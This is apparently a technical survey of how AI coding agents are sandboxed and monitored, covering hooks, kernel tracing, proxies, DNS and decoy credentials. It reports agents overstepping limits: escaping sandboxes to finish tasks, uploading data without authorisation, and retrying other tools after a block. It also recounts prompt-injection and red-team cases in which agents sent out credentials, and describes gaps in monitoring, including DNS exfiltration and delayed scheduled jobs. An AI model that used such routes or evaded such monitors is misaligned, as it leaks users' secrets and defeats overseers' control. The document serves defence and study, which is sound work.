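# Monitoring what AI agents do inside a sandbox: credential access, network egress and installed code

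## Limiting what an agent can do and seeing what it does

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can use tools such as a shell, a file editor or a web browser until it finishes a task. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex fix failing tests, upgrade the libraries a program depends on and propose changes to a codebase. For this work, an agent needs access to files, a network connection and usually some passwords or keys, and it can leak data or do damage through any of these.

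People who run agents restrict them by running them in an environment that provides only some files and network addresses. They also observe what the agents do within those limits, by recording which files they open, which programs they start and where they send data. One product can do both. A network filter, for example, can refuse a connection and log the refusal. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system that attempts to both contain and record an agent, but it separates existing products a little too neatly, into ordinary sandboxes that keep little evidence of what crossed their boundary and tracing tools that record an agent's actions without containing it.

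### Agents, tool calls and skills

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text, and a program around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls before the user gets an answer.

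Harnesses commonly keep a log of the agent's reasoning, calls and results, known as the trajectory. This log is coarse, so it can lack the details needed to investigate when something goes wrong. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a helper script that reads a folder of private keys and uploads them. The trajectory shows only the command that ran the script, not the files or the host that received them.

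A skill is an installable package of instructions that an agent uses for one kind of task. Anthropic (2025) created the format and released it as an open standard in December 2025. According to the format's site, Agent Skills, a skill is a folder with a required instruction file and optional scripts, reference documents and templates. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and description. It reads the full instructions when a task matches the description, and may then run the bundled scripts. A skill is therefore partly a program and partly advice, and Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. This makes a skill harder to judge from its files than an ordinary program, which matters because public marketplaces have carried malicious skills.

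### Why agents hold their users' credentials

A developer typically starts a coding agent from a terminal. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that the agent's command-line tools run with the same permissions as the user. Unless something restricts it, the agent can open whatever the user can open, including tokens for cloud accounts and the private SSH keys that log in to other machines. These are already on the disk, so nobody has to give them to the agent. The security company Sysdig examined three major agents and found that each also keeps its own API tokens in a predictable folder in the user's home directory, where any other process of the same user can read them.

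People give agents some of this access deliberately. An agent needs a key to call its model and often a token to submit code, and a general-purpose assistant needs access to the user's email and calendar accounts. People could issue narrower credentials for each job, but that takes work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that organisations often grant permissions too broadly when they design a system.

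The access also tends to grow. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. The article uses "blast radius" to mean the most damage an agent could do with its access. Wider access increases the blast radius, though better models may make failures less likely.

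### Containers and virtual machines

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do by restricting which files, processes and network addresses it can reach. Most sandboxes are containers or virtual machines. Programs in a container have their own view of the files and the network, but they share the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system that every program uses to open files and connections. A bug in that kernel can let code escape from the container into the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code that takes over that kernel must still get through the layer that separates the virtual machine from the host.

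NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation for agents because they run arbitrary code by design and could attack a shared kernel directly. The slowdown is often modest compared with the time taken by calls to the model. Ghosh's system gives every job its own "micro-VM", a type of stripped-down virtual machine that starts in a few hundred milliseconds or less.

A sandbox protects less if parts of the agent run outside it. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. NVIDIA describes the same pattern in many agent products, including for the scripts that skills use. When an agent is said to run in a sandbox, it is worth asking which of its tools the sandbox covers.

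### One API key, two approaches

Suppose a developer asks an agent to upgrade an outdated library. The agent is allowed to read the project folder and to connect to a package registry, a server from which programs download libraries. The folder also contains a settings file with an API key for the company's payment service, which the developer put there so that the tests would run. NVIDIA lists such files among the secrets that developers' workspaces often hold. When the agent searches the folder for the library's name, it reads the key along with everything else.

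With restriction alone, the sandbox keeps the agent away from the developer's other files and blocks every connection except those to the registry. If the agent then tries to send the key to an unknown website, the connection fails, whatever the reason for the attempt and whether or not anyone notices it.

The read still succeeds, because the key is inside the permitted folder. The registry is also still reachable, and it may permit more than downloads. Anthropic came to think of an allowlist, the list of permitted addresses, as a "capability grant", because it permits everything that a visitor can do at each address. If a registry accepts uploads, it can be used to store data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI's own agents used a permitted package service to communicate with one another.

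The developer can tighten the restriction by taking the key out of the folder. If the tests need the key, a proxy outside the sandbox can add it to outgoing requests, so the agent can use the payment service without seeing the key. Anthropic describes this arrangement in its developer documentation. Keeping the key out of the sandbox is the most complete solution in this case, but the developer has to know that the key is in the folder. With restrictions alone, the developer also can't tell afterwards whether the agent opened the file or what it sent to the registry, and strong isolation can hide the agent's activity from a company's other security software.

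Observation alone can reveal a possible leak but can't stop it. For example, a recorder might log that a process opened the settings file at 10:42 and sent four kilobytes to an outside address a second later. The developer then knows that the key may have leaked and can replace it, which is much better than finding out from the payment service's bill. But the log can be hard to interpret, because the test suite opens the same file every time it runs. If an attacker works through a trusted agent, the log may look entirely normal. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide describes a hypothetical but plausible case in which a hijacked purchasing agent approves payments under its own valid identity, and the normal-looking audit log delays discovery.

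Monitoring an agent prevents harm only if a person or program responds in time. A person who reads the log the next morning can replace a copied key. A program that halts the agent on an alert can prevent later actions, but the agent may already have copied the key, which takes very little time. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to set up logging, live monitoring and alerts, along with a means to interrupt or halt the agent. A check that runs before each action and can refuse it is a restriction, and it is only as good as the judgement behind it. Claude Code originally left that judgement to the user by asking permission at each step. In Anthropic's usage data, users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention to each one as requests accumulated.

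The case for using both restriction and observation is strong. Restriction works without anyone's attention but covers only what its designer thought of, and observation can show where the designer was wrong. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) presents the foundation's own monitoring tool as a complement to a sandbox, not a replacement for one. After the library upgrade, the developer would want to know what the agent read, what left the sandbox and what could have influenced the agent, especially any skill installed beforehand. If the agent read a key and sent it out, the developer needs to replace the key. If a skill's script did the reading, replacing the key achieves little unless the developer also removes the skill.

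### How a DNS lookup leaves the sandbox

Network traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress. A filter usually restricts it to destinations on an allowlist. In the example, the list contains only the registry. But before a program can connect to a host by name, it has to look up the host's numeric address through the Domain Name System (DNS).

NIST's *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (Rose, Liu and Gibson, 2026) describes how a computer finds the address for a domain name. A small component on the computer, the stub resolver, sends the name to a recursive server, often one run by the organisation or its internet provider. If the recursive server has no stored answer, it queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for the ending, such as .com. Those refer it to the servers for the particular domain, which return the address.

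The last servers to handle a DNS lookup are run by or for whoever registered the domain, and they receive the name that the program looked up. A program can therefore send information to an outsider in that name without connecting to anything itself, and a filter that examines only connections will miss it.

NVIDIA recommends limiting agents to trusted DNS resolvers. This helps, but a trusted resolver still forwards queries it cannot answer itself, so the protection depends largely on which queries its operator blocks and logs. Rose and colleagues recommend using DNS both to enforce policy and as a source of logs. The agent needs to look up very few names for the library upgrade, so a request for any other name would be worth checking.

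### Users, models and attackers

Anthropic sorts the risks by where they start. A user may direct the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. In the example, the developer might paste in a command without understanding it. The model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for, such as uploading the settings file somewhere in an attempt to debug the tests. Or an outsider may attack, either by conventional means or by prompt injection, which places instructions where the agent will read them in order to get it to follow them. The documentation of the new library might contain such instructions.

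The second possibility is realistic. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent had already retrieved the right data locally, but it uploaded the data to a public text-sharing site without authorisation, solely to get a web address it could cite. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. The company thinks more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

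The categories overlap in practice. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. An attacker wrote the instruction, a careless user delivered it, and the model followed it. Defences that compare the agent's behaviour with the user's wishes could not have caught this, because the user had typed the request. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have worked whatever the cause. A recorder would also have caught the act, but it would have had to capture the prompt as well as the file access to show how the incident began, which the developer needs to know to decide what to do next.

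### Precision, recall and false positive rate

A monitor can miss harmful runs or flag harmless ones, and three figures describe these errors. In 10 of 1,000 hypothetical runs, an agent sends a key somewhere it should not. The monitor flags 28 runs, made up of 8 of the 10 harmful ones and 20 of the 990 harmless ones.

- Recall is the share of bad runs that the monitor catches: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 8 of 28, or about 29%.
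- The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags: 20 of 990, or about 2%.

Even at a false positive rate of 2%, most of a monitor's alarms are false, because harmless runs are far more common than harmful ones. Precision depends on how rare harmful runs are, so a monitor that does well on a test set made up half of attacks can be a nuisance in daily use.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model decides which commands to allow, show the same effect. The second model blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of those that go beyond what the user wanted. If 50 commands in 10,000 went beyond what the user wanted, it would block about 41 of them and 40 harmless ones, so about half of its blocks would be justified. If only 5 did, fewer than one in ten blocks would be justified.

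If a monitor raises no false alarms in a small test of 50 harmless runs, its false positive rate could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Recall is even harder to measure outside a test, because missed cases raise no alarms to count.

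## Where monitoring can be placed and what each place reveals

A monitor can flag only what it records, and what it records depends on its position between the model and the outside world. When the agent in the library example runs the tests, the harness passes the model's request to a shell, the shell starts the test program, and the test program opens files and connections through the kernel. Some of those connections cross the network. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) sorts logging methods partly by whether they intercept this activity at a tool, gateway, protocol or system boundary. The table compares five positions.

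| Position | What it records | What it leaves out | Who could falsify it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Stated reasoning, tool calls, results | What a script does once it starts | The agent, or a program running as the same user | Storage and some delay |
| Hook on tool calls | Each call and its arguments | What a script does; often the prompt | A user with administrator rights | Upkeep for every harness |
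| Kernel | Program starts, opened files, connections | The reason for them | Whoever controls the kernel or the recorder | Administrator rights, large logs |
| Proxy or resolver | Destinations and names; contents if the proxy decrypts | File reads; usually which program made the request | Whoever controls the proxy or resolver | Delay, and exposure of decrypted data |
| Outside a virtual machine | Traffic across the boundary, changes to shared folders | Whatever stays inside | Whoever controls the host | Loss of detail |

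### The trajectory

Most harnesses already keep a trajectory, so collecting one takes little extra work. People and other models often review it for signs of misbehaviour, since it includes the agent's stated reasons.

The trajectory's smallest unit is a single tool call. Bühler and colleagues analysed a run in which an agent, checking a bibliography for invented references, wrote a short program to look up seven titles. The trajectory records this as one action, while the operating system's record contains 35 connections to the citation service. This gap arises without any concealment, because the harness only hands the program to the shell, waits for it to finish and stores the text it prints. The files the program opens and the hosts it contacts appear in the trajectory only if the program prints them.

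The agent also supplies much of the trajectory, so Bühler and colleagues treat it as evidence only to the extent that the agent cooperates. Some model providers encrypt the reasoning they return, which leaves a list of actions without explanations. Anthropic points out that even an accurate trajectory may show an attack only as a successful, authorised call.

More detailed logging has drawbacks. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an agent that waits for each record to be written runs more slowly, while one that writes records in the background may store them out of order or lose the last few in a crash. It recommends treating missing events as failures and keeping the gap visible, so that an investigator does not mistake a lost record for a period with no activity.

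### Hooks on tool calls

A hook is a program that the harness starts at set points, for example just before it runs a shell command. The harness sends the hook a description of the action, and for some events it waits for the hook to tell it whether to allow the action, refuse it or ask the user. A hook can thus record or stop an action before it happens.

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the software company monitored Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, on its own machines. Cursor ran a 280-line script at each hook, and the script logged more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines in about two months. The log records the user, machine, tool, command line and file path, as well as the outside tool servers that agents connect to. Elastic had previously listed only the servers that people remembered to mention. With the log, it found more than 300, 86% of which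 only one or two people used.

The script returns "allow" for every action before it writes to the log, so that a logging fault cannot stall a developer's agent. By default, Cursor also lets an action proceed if the hook crashes. This keeps developers from resenting the hooks, but leaves some lines missing from the log. An organisation that wanted hooks to block dangerous actions would need Cursor's opposite setting, which blocks an action if the hook crashes.

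A hook receives the tool call but not its consequences, so it has the same blind spot as the trajectory. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) acknowledges this limit in its hook-based tool, Prempti, which records the two commands an agent uses to compile and run a program but not what the program does.

Hooks are also fairly easy to tamper with. A developer with administrator rights can remove them or edit the script, and on a Mac the user can change the log before the collector uploads it. To detect tampering, Elastic relies on spotting machines that stay active but stop sending events. That would catch someone who removed the hooks, but probably not someone who altered a single line. Some gaps occurred without tampering, because the hooks did nothing until the developer restarted Cursor, even though the installation reports showed success on every machine.

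The log records in detail how individual engineers work, so to protect their privacy Elastic restricted access to a small team and left out file contents, prompts and model responses. Developers accepted the monitoring more easily as a result, but the log has no record of what anyone asked the agent to do.

### Numbat

Perplexity, the AI search company, open-sourced a tool called numbat at the end of July 2026 (Open Source For You, *Perplexity Open Sources Numbat To Secure Local AI Coding Agents*). Every harness has its own hooks and log format, and *When Hard Boundaries Meet Harness Fragmentation* (2026) presents numbat as a way to bring them into a common form. Numbat uses hooks, the telemetry harnesses send out and the session files they leave on disk. Its rules cover behaviour such as reading secrets, exfiltration, tampering and persistence, and according to SAPinsider it can also detect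 risky behaviour spread over several steps.

In *numbat*, McRee (2026) describes running the tool on their own system and being surprised by how many agents it found. McRee then had Claude Code scan a network, an easy test chosen to trigger one particular rule, and numbat recorded the finding. The test shows that the rule works, but it doesn't measure how often numbat misses an attack or flags ordinary work. By default, numbat only records, and an administrator has to turn on blocking for chosen rules.

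After an alert, numbat can package the related events into a case file with cryptographic hashes, which reveal any later change to the evidence but not whether it was accurate when collected. Like the harnesses whose reports it relies on, numbat can't detect what a script does internally. By default, it stores its records in the user's home folder, where an unrestricted agent working under the same account could normally access them. It can reduce that risk by sending the records to another machine.

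### The kernel

A program must make a system call, a request to the kernel, to open a file, start another program or connect to a host. On Linux, an administrator can record these calls with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel after an automatic safety check. The recording can cover every program the agent starts, without any change to the agent.

*AI coding agents are running on your machines* (Hernández and Lo Prete, 2026) describes a captured session in which the agent went through five rounds of tool use in ten seconds. The developer saw a single response, while the kernel record contained 64 program starts and several outbound connections.

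The record doesn't show why the agent acted. If the test program opens the settings file that contains the payment key, the system call is the same whether the agent ran the tests to check the upgrade or to follow an instruction planted in the library's documentation. The reason is in the text the agent exchanges with the model, which is encrypted as it crosses the network. Tigera's *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents* therefore recommends using eBPF to control what a process may access, and a proxy that can decrypt traffic to judge what the process sends.

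King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured how much each kind of record helps to detect attacks. They ran an agent in 4,047 sessions, building attacks into many of them, and kept both a system-call trace and the application's record (the prompt, tool descriptions and transcript). They then tested ten detectors, scoring each by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random attack session as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

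| Attack | Application record | Kernel trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool quietly copies a secret into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Retrieved documents carry hidden instructions | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| The attack skews the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

The copied secret never appears in the transcript, and the hidden instructions change the agent's text without causing distinctive system calls. The figures may slightly overstate the kernel trace's performance, because a session counted as an attack only if the recorded evidence matched the attack's expected signature, which for some attacks was a pattern of system calls. Even so, King and colleagues make a good case for keeping both the transcript and the kernel trace.

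The kernel trace is also hard to interpret. On the most informative kernel measure, the median attack session looked like the median harmless one, and the two groups differed only in their extreme values. Falco, a widely used open-source monitor that raises alerts on system calls, scored only 0.565 with its default rules, which suit servers better than agents.

An investigator must also be able to tell which agent caused an event. Hernández and Lo Prete had to identify Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex separately, because they run as three different kinds of program. King and colleagues gave each session its own container and recorder. A check of 8,240 events from concurrent sessions found none in the wrong log. This setup does not cover agents built into desktop applications, or agents already running when the recording starts.

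An ordinary program cannot easily alter a record made in the kernel, but an attacker who controls the kernel can. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) state in *Agent-Warden* that they trust the kernel, eBPF and the privileged program that loads their monitor. King and colleagues ran their recorder inside the agent's own container, where a malicious agent could in principle interfere with it. The trace would include the attempt, but their detectors did not use that signal.

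Kernel recording slows the computer only slightly. Cui and colleagues measured delays of 0.2% to 3.5% for a recorder that tracks how processes influence one another through files. Storing and interpreting the output is probably a larger burden than recording it, because sessions in the study by King and colleagues averaged about 3,500 events each.

### AgentSight

AgentSight is an open-source tool meant to supply the missing reasons for an agent's actions by recording the model's messages together with the system calls (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, *AgentSight*, 2025). It attaches probes to the functions that encrypt the agent's outgoing messages and decrypt the replies, and copies the readable text. Other probes record program starts, opened files and connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only the events that come from the agent, the programs it started, the programs those started, and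 so on.

AgentSight then has to work out which model response led to each system call. It checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the call came shortly after the response (within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds) and whether the call contains a file name, web address or command from the response. For example, if a response says to read the settings file and a program started by the agent opens that file 200 milliseconds later, all three checks link the call to that response. A second language model, prompted to act as a security analyst, reads the combined trace and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

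Zheng and colleagues tried this on three cases. In one, they asked an agent to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page containing a hidden prompt. The agent obeyed the prompt, read a system file that lists user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, which covered the whole chain from the web page to the upload. The second model rated the trace as an attack with high confidence because the actions did not fit the task. In another case, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the last case, six coding agents worked on one codebase, and the monitoring showed that some were waiting for files that others had locked.

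These demonstrations do not show how often the method succeeds. Zheng and colleagues report no test on harmless runs, so the false positive rate is unknown. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, and Bühler and colleagues warn that such text can mislead a model acting as judge.

The overhead is easier to check because *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured it again with a newer version of Claude Code and similar tasks.

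| Added time | Zheng and colleagues, 3 runs | Bao and colleagues, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a codebase | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The identical averages are partly luck. An agent's running time varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7% to 85% of the median in measurements by Bühler and colleagues. Three or five runs are therefore too few to measure the slowdown to within a percentage point, though it does look small. The price of running the second model is extra.

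Bao and colleagues identify a weakness in how AgentSight connects events. An agent can leave behind a scheduled job that runs an hour later. The system's scheduler starts the job, so the job does not descend from the agent and falls far outside the time window. Their tool, AgentLoupe, labels each file the agent writes with the model exchange responsible, and passes the label to any process that later opens the file. In two staged cases it traced a delayed action back to the original prompt, and added 4.5% to 8.0% to the running time. They inferred from AgentSight's design that it would fail in these cases, and left a side-by-side test for future work. They have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated events.

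The documentation for eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight* lists some practical limits. Kernel recording needs Linux and administrator rights. On Windows and macOS, the tool reads the session files that agents write themselves, so its records have the same weaknesses as those files. It cannot capture Cursor's exchanges with the model through eBPF. The databases it creates can contain prompts, responses and file paths, which makes them worth stealing too.

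### Proxies and resolvers

A proxy relays an agent's connections to the outside. If the sandbox leaves no route except the proxy and the DNS resolver, their logs cover every attempt to send data out. The resolver's log contains the names that programs looked up, including any used to carry data. A simple proxy's log contains destinations, times and amounts of data. Neither log shows which files the agent read beforehand, and identifying the program that made a request usually requires another record.

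A list of the destinations an agent contacts may not reveal a leak. In a case that outsiders disclosed to Anthropic, hidden instructions led Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work, to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy checked the destination address and allowed the upload, because Cowork has to contact that address to function. Anthropic has since added a proxy that intercepts these requests and rejects any that do not carry the session's own token.

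A proxy that decrypts traffic can make such distinctions, but the agent's programs must accept its certificate, and whoever runs it can read everything in the traffic, including passwords. Inspection also takes time. Anthropic accepts some delay to check tool results before they reach the model, because a log examined later might show nothing wrong. The agent can't easily falsify the records of a proxy outside the sandbox, but the proxy may have faults of its own. In Anthropic's products, the standard isolation software held up, but the company's custom proxy failed.

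### Outside a virtual machine

Virtual machines provide strong isolation but severely limit what can be monitored from outside. The first version of Claude Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. Customers' security teams asked why they could not monitor activity inside it with their endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which companies install on employees' computers to record and respond to suspicious activity. Anthropic explains that the isolation that contained Claude also blocked EDR's view. Cowork appears to EDR as one opaque process. A monitor on the host can still observe network traffic crossing the boundary and changes to shared folders, but not the programs inside the virtual machine or the private files they open.

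Anthropic later moved the loop that queries the model out of Cowork's virtual machine and onto the host, because a failure of the virtual machine had made the whole product unusable. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because they were harder to audit inside the virtual machine. The code that Claude runs stayed in the virtual machine, so the activity that would interest an investigator most is still hidden from EDR.

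As a partial remedy, administrators can export Cowork's event logs after the fact, which Anthropic says "is not the same as live monitoring". An export comes too late to stop a leak, and because Cowork produces the logs itself, they are not an independent record.

A recorder inside the virtual machine would restore much of the detail. Bühler and colleagues' AgentSpy system works this way and copies its records out when the run ends. Code that took over the virtual machine's kernel could still tamper with records not yet copied out. Sending events out continuously would reduce that risk and also allow live alerts.

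### Approval by people

Claude Code's permission prompts are also a form of monitoring, since they show each action to a person before it happens. Users approved 93% of requests, but most were probably harmless, so the rate doesn't prove carelessness. The decline in users' attention is more worrying, and Anthropic noticed signs of fatigue within weeks of the launch.

The company then added a sandbox in which Claude Code can write within the project folder without asking and has no network access by default. The number of permission prompts fell by 84%. This figure doesn't directly measure harm, but with fewer prompts, users can give each one more thought.

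Experienced users automatically approve actions about twice as often as new users, and they interrupt the agent more often. They seem to let it work and step in when it goes wrong, which requires them to notice the problem. Anthropic expects noticing problems to become harder as agents write more ambitious commands and people supervise several agents at once.

### Containment first or observation first

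Anthropic puts containment first because any defence that relies on judgement will sometimes miss an attack, and a boundary can stop an attack without having to recognise it. Anthropic's model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect in the exercise with the cloud credentials, or when Cowork sent files to a permitted address.

Hernández and Lo Prete, who work at Sysdig, put observation first. The code of an ordinary server program limits what it will do, so its owner can learn which files and hosts it normally uses. An agent's behaviour depends on a prompt that changes every time, and it is designed to take a very broad range of legitimate actions. A Sysdig article states that traditional behavioural baselines "do not work for AI agents". Hernández and Lo Prete also distrust sandboxes that an agent's own software enforces, since an attacker who manipulates the agent may get it to switch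 them off. They would record activity at the kernel level, which the agent can't influence, and raise alerts on a few clearly suspicious acts, such as an unrelated program reading an agent's stored tokens.

Sysdig sells this kind of monitoring and Anthropic sells agents, so both have a commercial interest in what they emphasize. The objection to self-enforced sandboxes is sound, and Anthropic partly concedes it. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce it for each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user clicking to approve can let a command run unsandboxed. The objection is much weaker against a virtual machine.

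If nobody can predict what an agent will legitimately do, deciding which recorded actions are abnormal is as hard as writing a tight allowlist. A short list of forbidden actions avoids some of this difficulty, but it cannot be complete.

In the library example, the disagreement matters little for the payment key, because the developer can keep it out of the sandbox. It matters more for the package registry, which the agent has to use. The developer needs a record of what the agent sends there, and ideally a check on it. A company that chooses strong isolation has to build in this recording from the start. Otherwise it may find, as Cowork's customers did, that its existing security software can no longer provide a record.

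## Tools for credentials: recording reads, planting decoys and keeping secrets outside

A developer who suspects a leak needs to know whether the agent opened the file that holds the key, and what it did next. Security software on many computers already records file openings, so the simplest tool is a rule that picks out those involving files with keys. Companies can also plant fake keys that nobody should use, or keep the real keys where the agent can't read them.

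### Rules for credential reads

A rule for detecting credential reads starts with a list of places where computers store secrets, such as the folder for cloud keys, the browser's password database and the system keychain. The rule must also identify the program that opened the file, because a browser needs to open its own password database, while a coding agent almost never has a reason to.

Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) is a published rule of this type that raises a high-severity alert when a program named Claude, Cursor, Codex or the like opens, creates or changes a file with one of about two dozen names. Claude's desktop app on Windows has a file with the same name as a sensitive browser file, so an earlier version of the rule exempted it. By September 2026, Elastic had extended the exemption to other applications' files of that name and added agents such as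 Windsurf and Goose to the list of programs. Elastic still labels the rule's noise as medium.

The rule covers less than its title suggests. Elastic notes that on Linux the rule receives only file-creation events, so it can't yet detect an ordinary read there. Its list contains well-known credential stores but not the settings files of particular projects, so it would not have flagged the payment key in the library example unless the developer's company had added that file to the list.

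Agents often open a file through a script, so the log names Python or another general-purpose program. The rule therefore has to check the parent process, which is the program that started this one. Another rule from Elastic (2026) does this, giving top priority to existing security alerts if the program involved or its direct parent is an AI coding tool. But Hernández and Lo Prete recorded process trees several levels deep, so the agent may be further up than the direct parent. Their rules at Sysdig use the chain of ancestors to attribute an action to an agent.

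### Why a read alone proves little

Suppose the developer asks the agent to submit the finished upgrade to the company's code server. The agent runs Git, Git starts the SSH program, and SSH opens the developer's private key to log in. A rule based on process ancestry will match this requested login just as it would match a theft, because in both cases a descendant of the agent opens a private key.

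Such cases are common. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers one week in June 2026 on customers' Windows machines. Credential access made up 56.2% of the blocking-rule hits traced to AI agents, counted per machine. The largest group came from a rule against decrypting credentials stored in a browser. In one example, Claude Code was using a popular browser automation skill that had to decrypt the browser's data to work. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign but thinks the rule should have fired.

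In a less clear case, Claude closed the user's browsers, ran a script that opened their credential stores, and listed the credentials saved in Windows. Sophos does not settle whether this was malicious, but says it would be enough to get an analyst on a call. The figures don't give a false positive rate because they include only activity that the rules flagged, but they suggest that an analyst who treated every credential read by an agent as theft would waste a lot of time.

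A read followed by an outbound connection is stronger evidence than a read alone. In its investigation guide for the read rule, Elastic tells analysts to look for signs of data leaving the machine around the same time, and for reads of several sensitive folders in a row. Another Elastic rule, *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity*, raises an alert only when an AI tool prepares data in a way that suggests exfiltration and then uses the network.

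The destination of the connection matters because the harness sends the result of every tool call to the model's provider, so an outbound connection follows every read. Submitting code over SSH also involves a key and a connection. A useful rule has to ignore these expected destinations, which means it would miss a theft like the one from Claude Cowork, where the files left through Anthropic's own address. The rule is still valuable for other destinations. If an unfamiliar script opens a private key and then contacts an address that nobody on the team recognises, the developer should replace the key without waiting for proof.

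### Prempti and Sysdig's rules

Prempti applies rules of this kind before the agent acts. The team behind the open-source monitor Falco introduced it on 12 May 2026 as an experimental project, according to CNCF. Before each tool call, the harness runs Prempti's hook, which sends Falco's rule engine the name of the tool, the command or file path and the current folder. The engine returns a verdict to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. If it denies the call, the agent receives a message explaining why.

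Prempti runs in guardrails mode by default, enforcing its rules' verdicts. In monitor mode, it only logs what the rules would have flagged. CNCF recommends using monitor mode for the first few sessions to learn what the agent normally touches and adjust the rules before they block anything.

The default rules cover six areas:

- files outside the project folder, where Prempti logs the access or asks the user
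- sensitive files, including SSH keys, cloud credentials and the settings files in which projects often keep secrets
- attempts to switch off the agent's own sandbox
- known threats, such as credential theft and installing software from malicious hosts
- tampering with skills or with the settings for outside tool servers
- changes that would outlast the session, such as new hooks

These defaults could protect the payment key if it is in a common kind of settings file, because Prempti refuses when the agent tries to open such a file with its reading tool. But when the agent runs the test suite, the tests open the same file, and Prempti, like any hook on tool calls, receives only the command that started them.

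After a refusal, the agent can also try something else. In one case Sophos describes, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer. Sophos's software blocked the Windows tool it chose, so Codex tried several variations and then a different tool. The download wasn't malicious, but the case shows how a capable agent may respond to a denied action. The Falco team warns that a determined agent might also find a path that Prempti's hook doesn't cover.

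Sysdig's rules run on the same Falco technology, but at the kernel level. Hernández and Lo Prete describe four patterns that raise an alert: someone installs an agent, an agent reads sensitive files, an unrelated program opens the folder where an agent stores its tokens, or someone starts an agent with an option that disables its safety controls. The last alert arrives before the agent has done anything. The rules don't need to infer the agent's intent, because an agent hijacked through a document or a tool server still has to open the file.

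| | Prempti | Sysdig's rules |
|---|---|---|
| What they examine | Tool calls the agent declares | System calls by the agent and its descendants |
| Scripts the agent starts | Only the starting command | Files opened and programs started |
| Response to a sensitive read | Can refuse it in advance | Alert for investigation |
| Agents covered | Claude Code; Codex planned | Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex |
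| Availability | Free and open source | Sysdig's customers |

In *Runtime security for AI coding agents*, Carter (2026) announced Sysdig's rules and claimed that they distinguish normal use of an agent from risky or malicious use. Hernández and Lo Prete add that Sysdig tuned the rules on production workloads. Neither article gives a detection rate or a false positive rate, and CNCF gives neither for Prempti. The two approaches work well together, and Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* recommends running kernel-level Falco alongside Prempti on Linux.

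### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks like a real key but grants no access to anything of value. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* uses the common name "honeytoken" for data whose only purpose is to raise an alert. Since nobody has a legitimate reason to use the decoy, the defender doesn't have to separate theft from ordinary work, as they would with a real SSH key. The alert should go off when someone uses the decoy rather than when something reads it, because an agent searching a folder for a library's name will read every file there, including the decoys.

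One published trial, *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026), tested the case closest to the library example, in which hidden instructions hijack a user's own agent. The system gave agents three fake tools and five fake credentials, and checked the values in each tool call against an allowlist. It raised no false alarms in 485 runs of normal tasks, which puts the false positive rate below about 0.8%. Those runs were 97 tasks, each run five times on one model, GPT-4o-mini, so they cover less variety than the total suggests.

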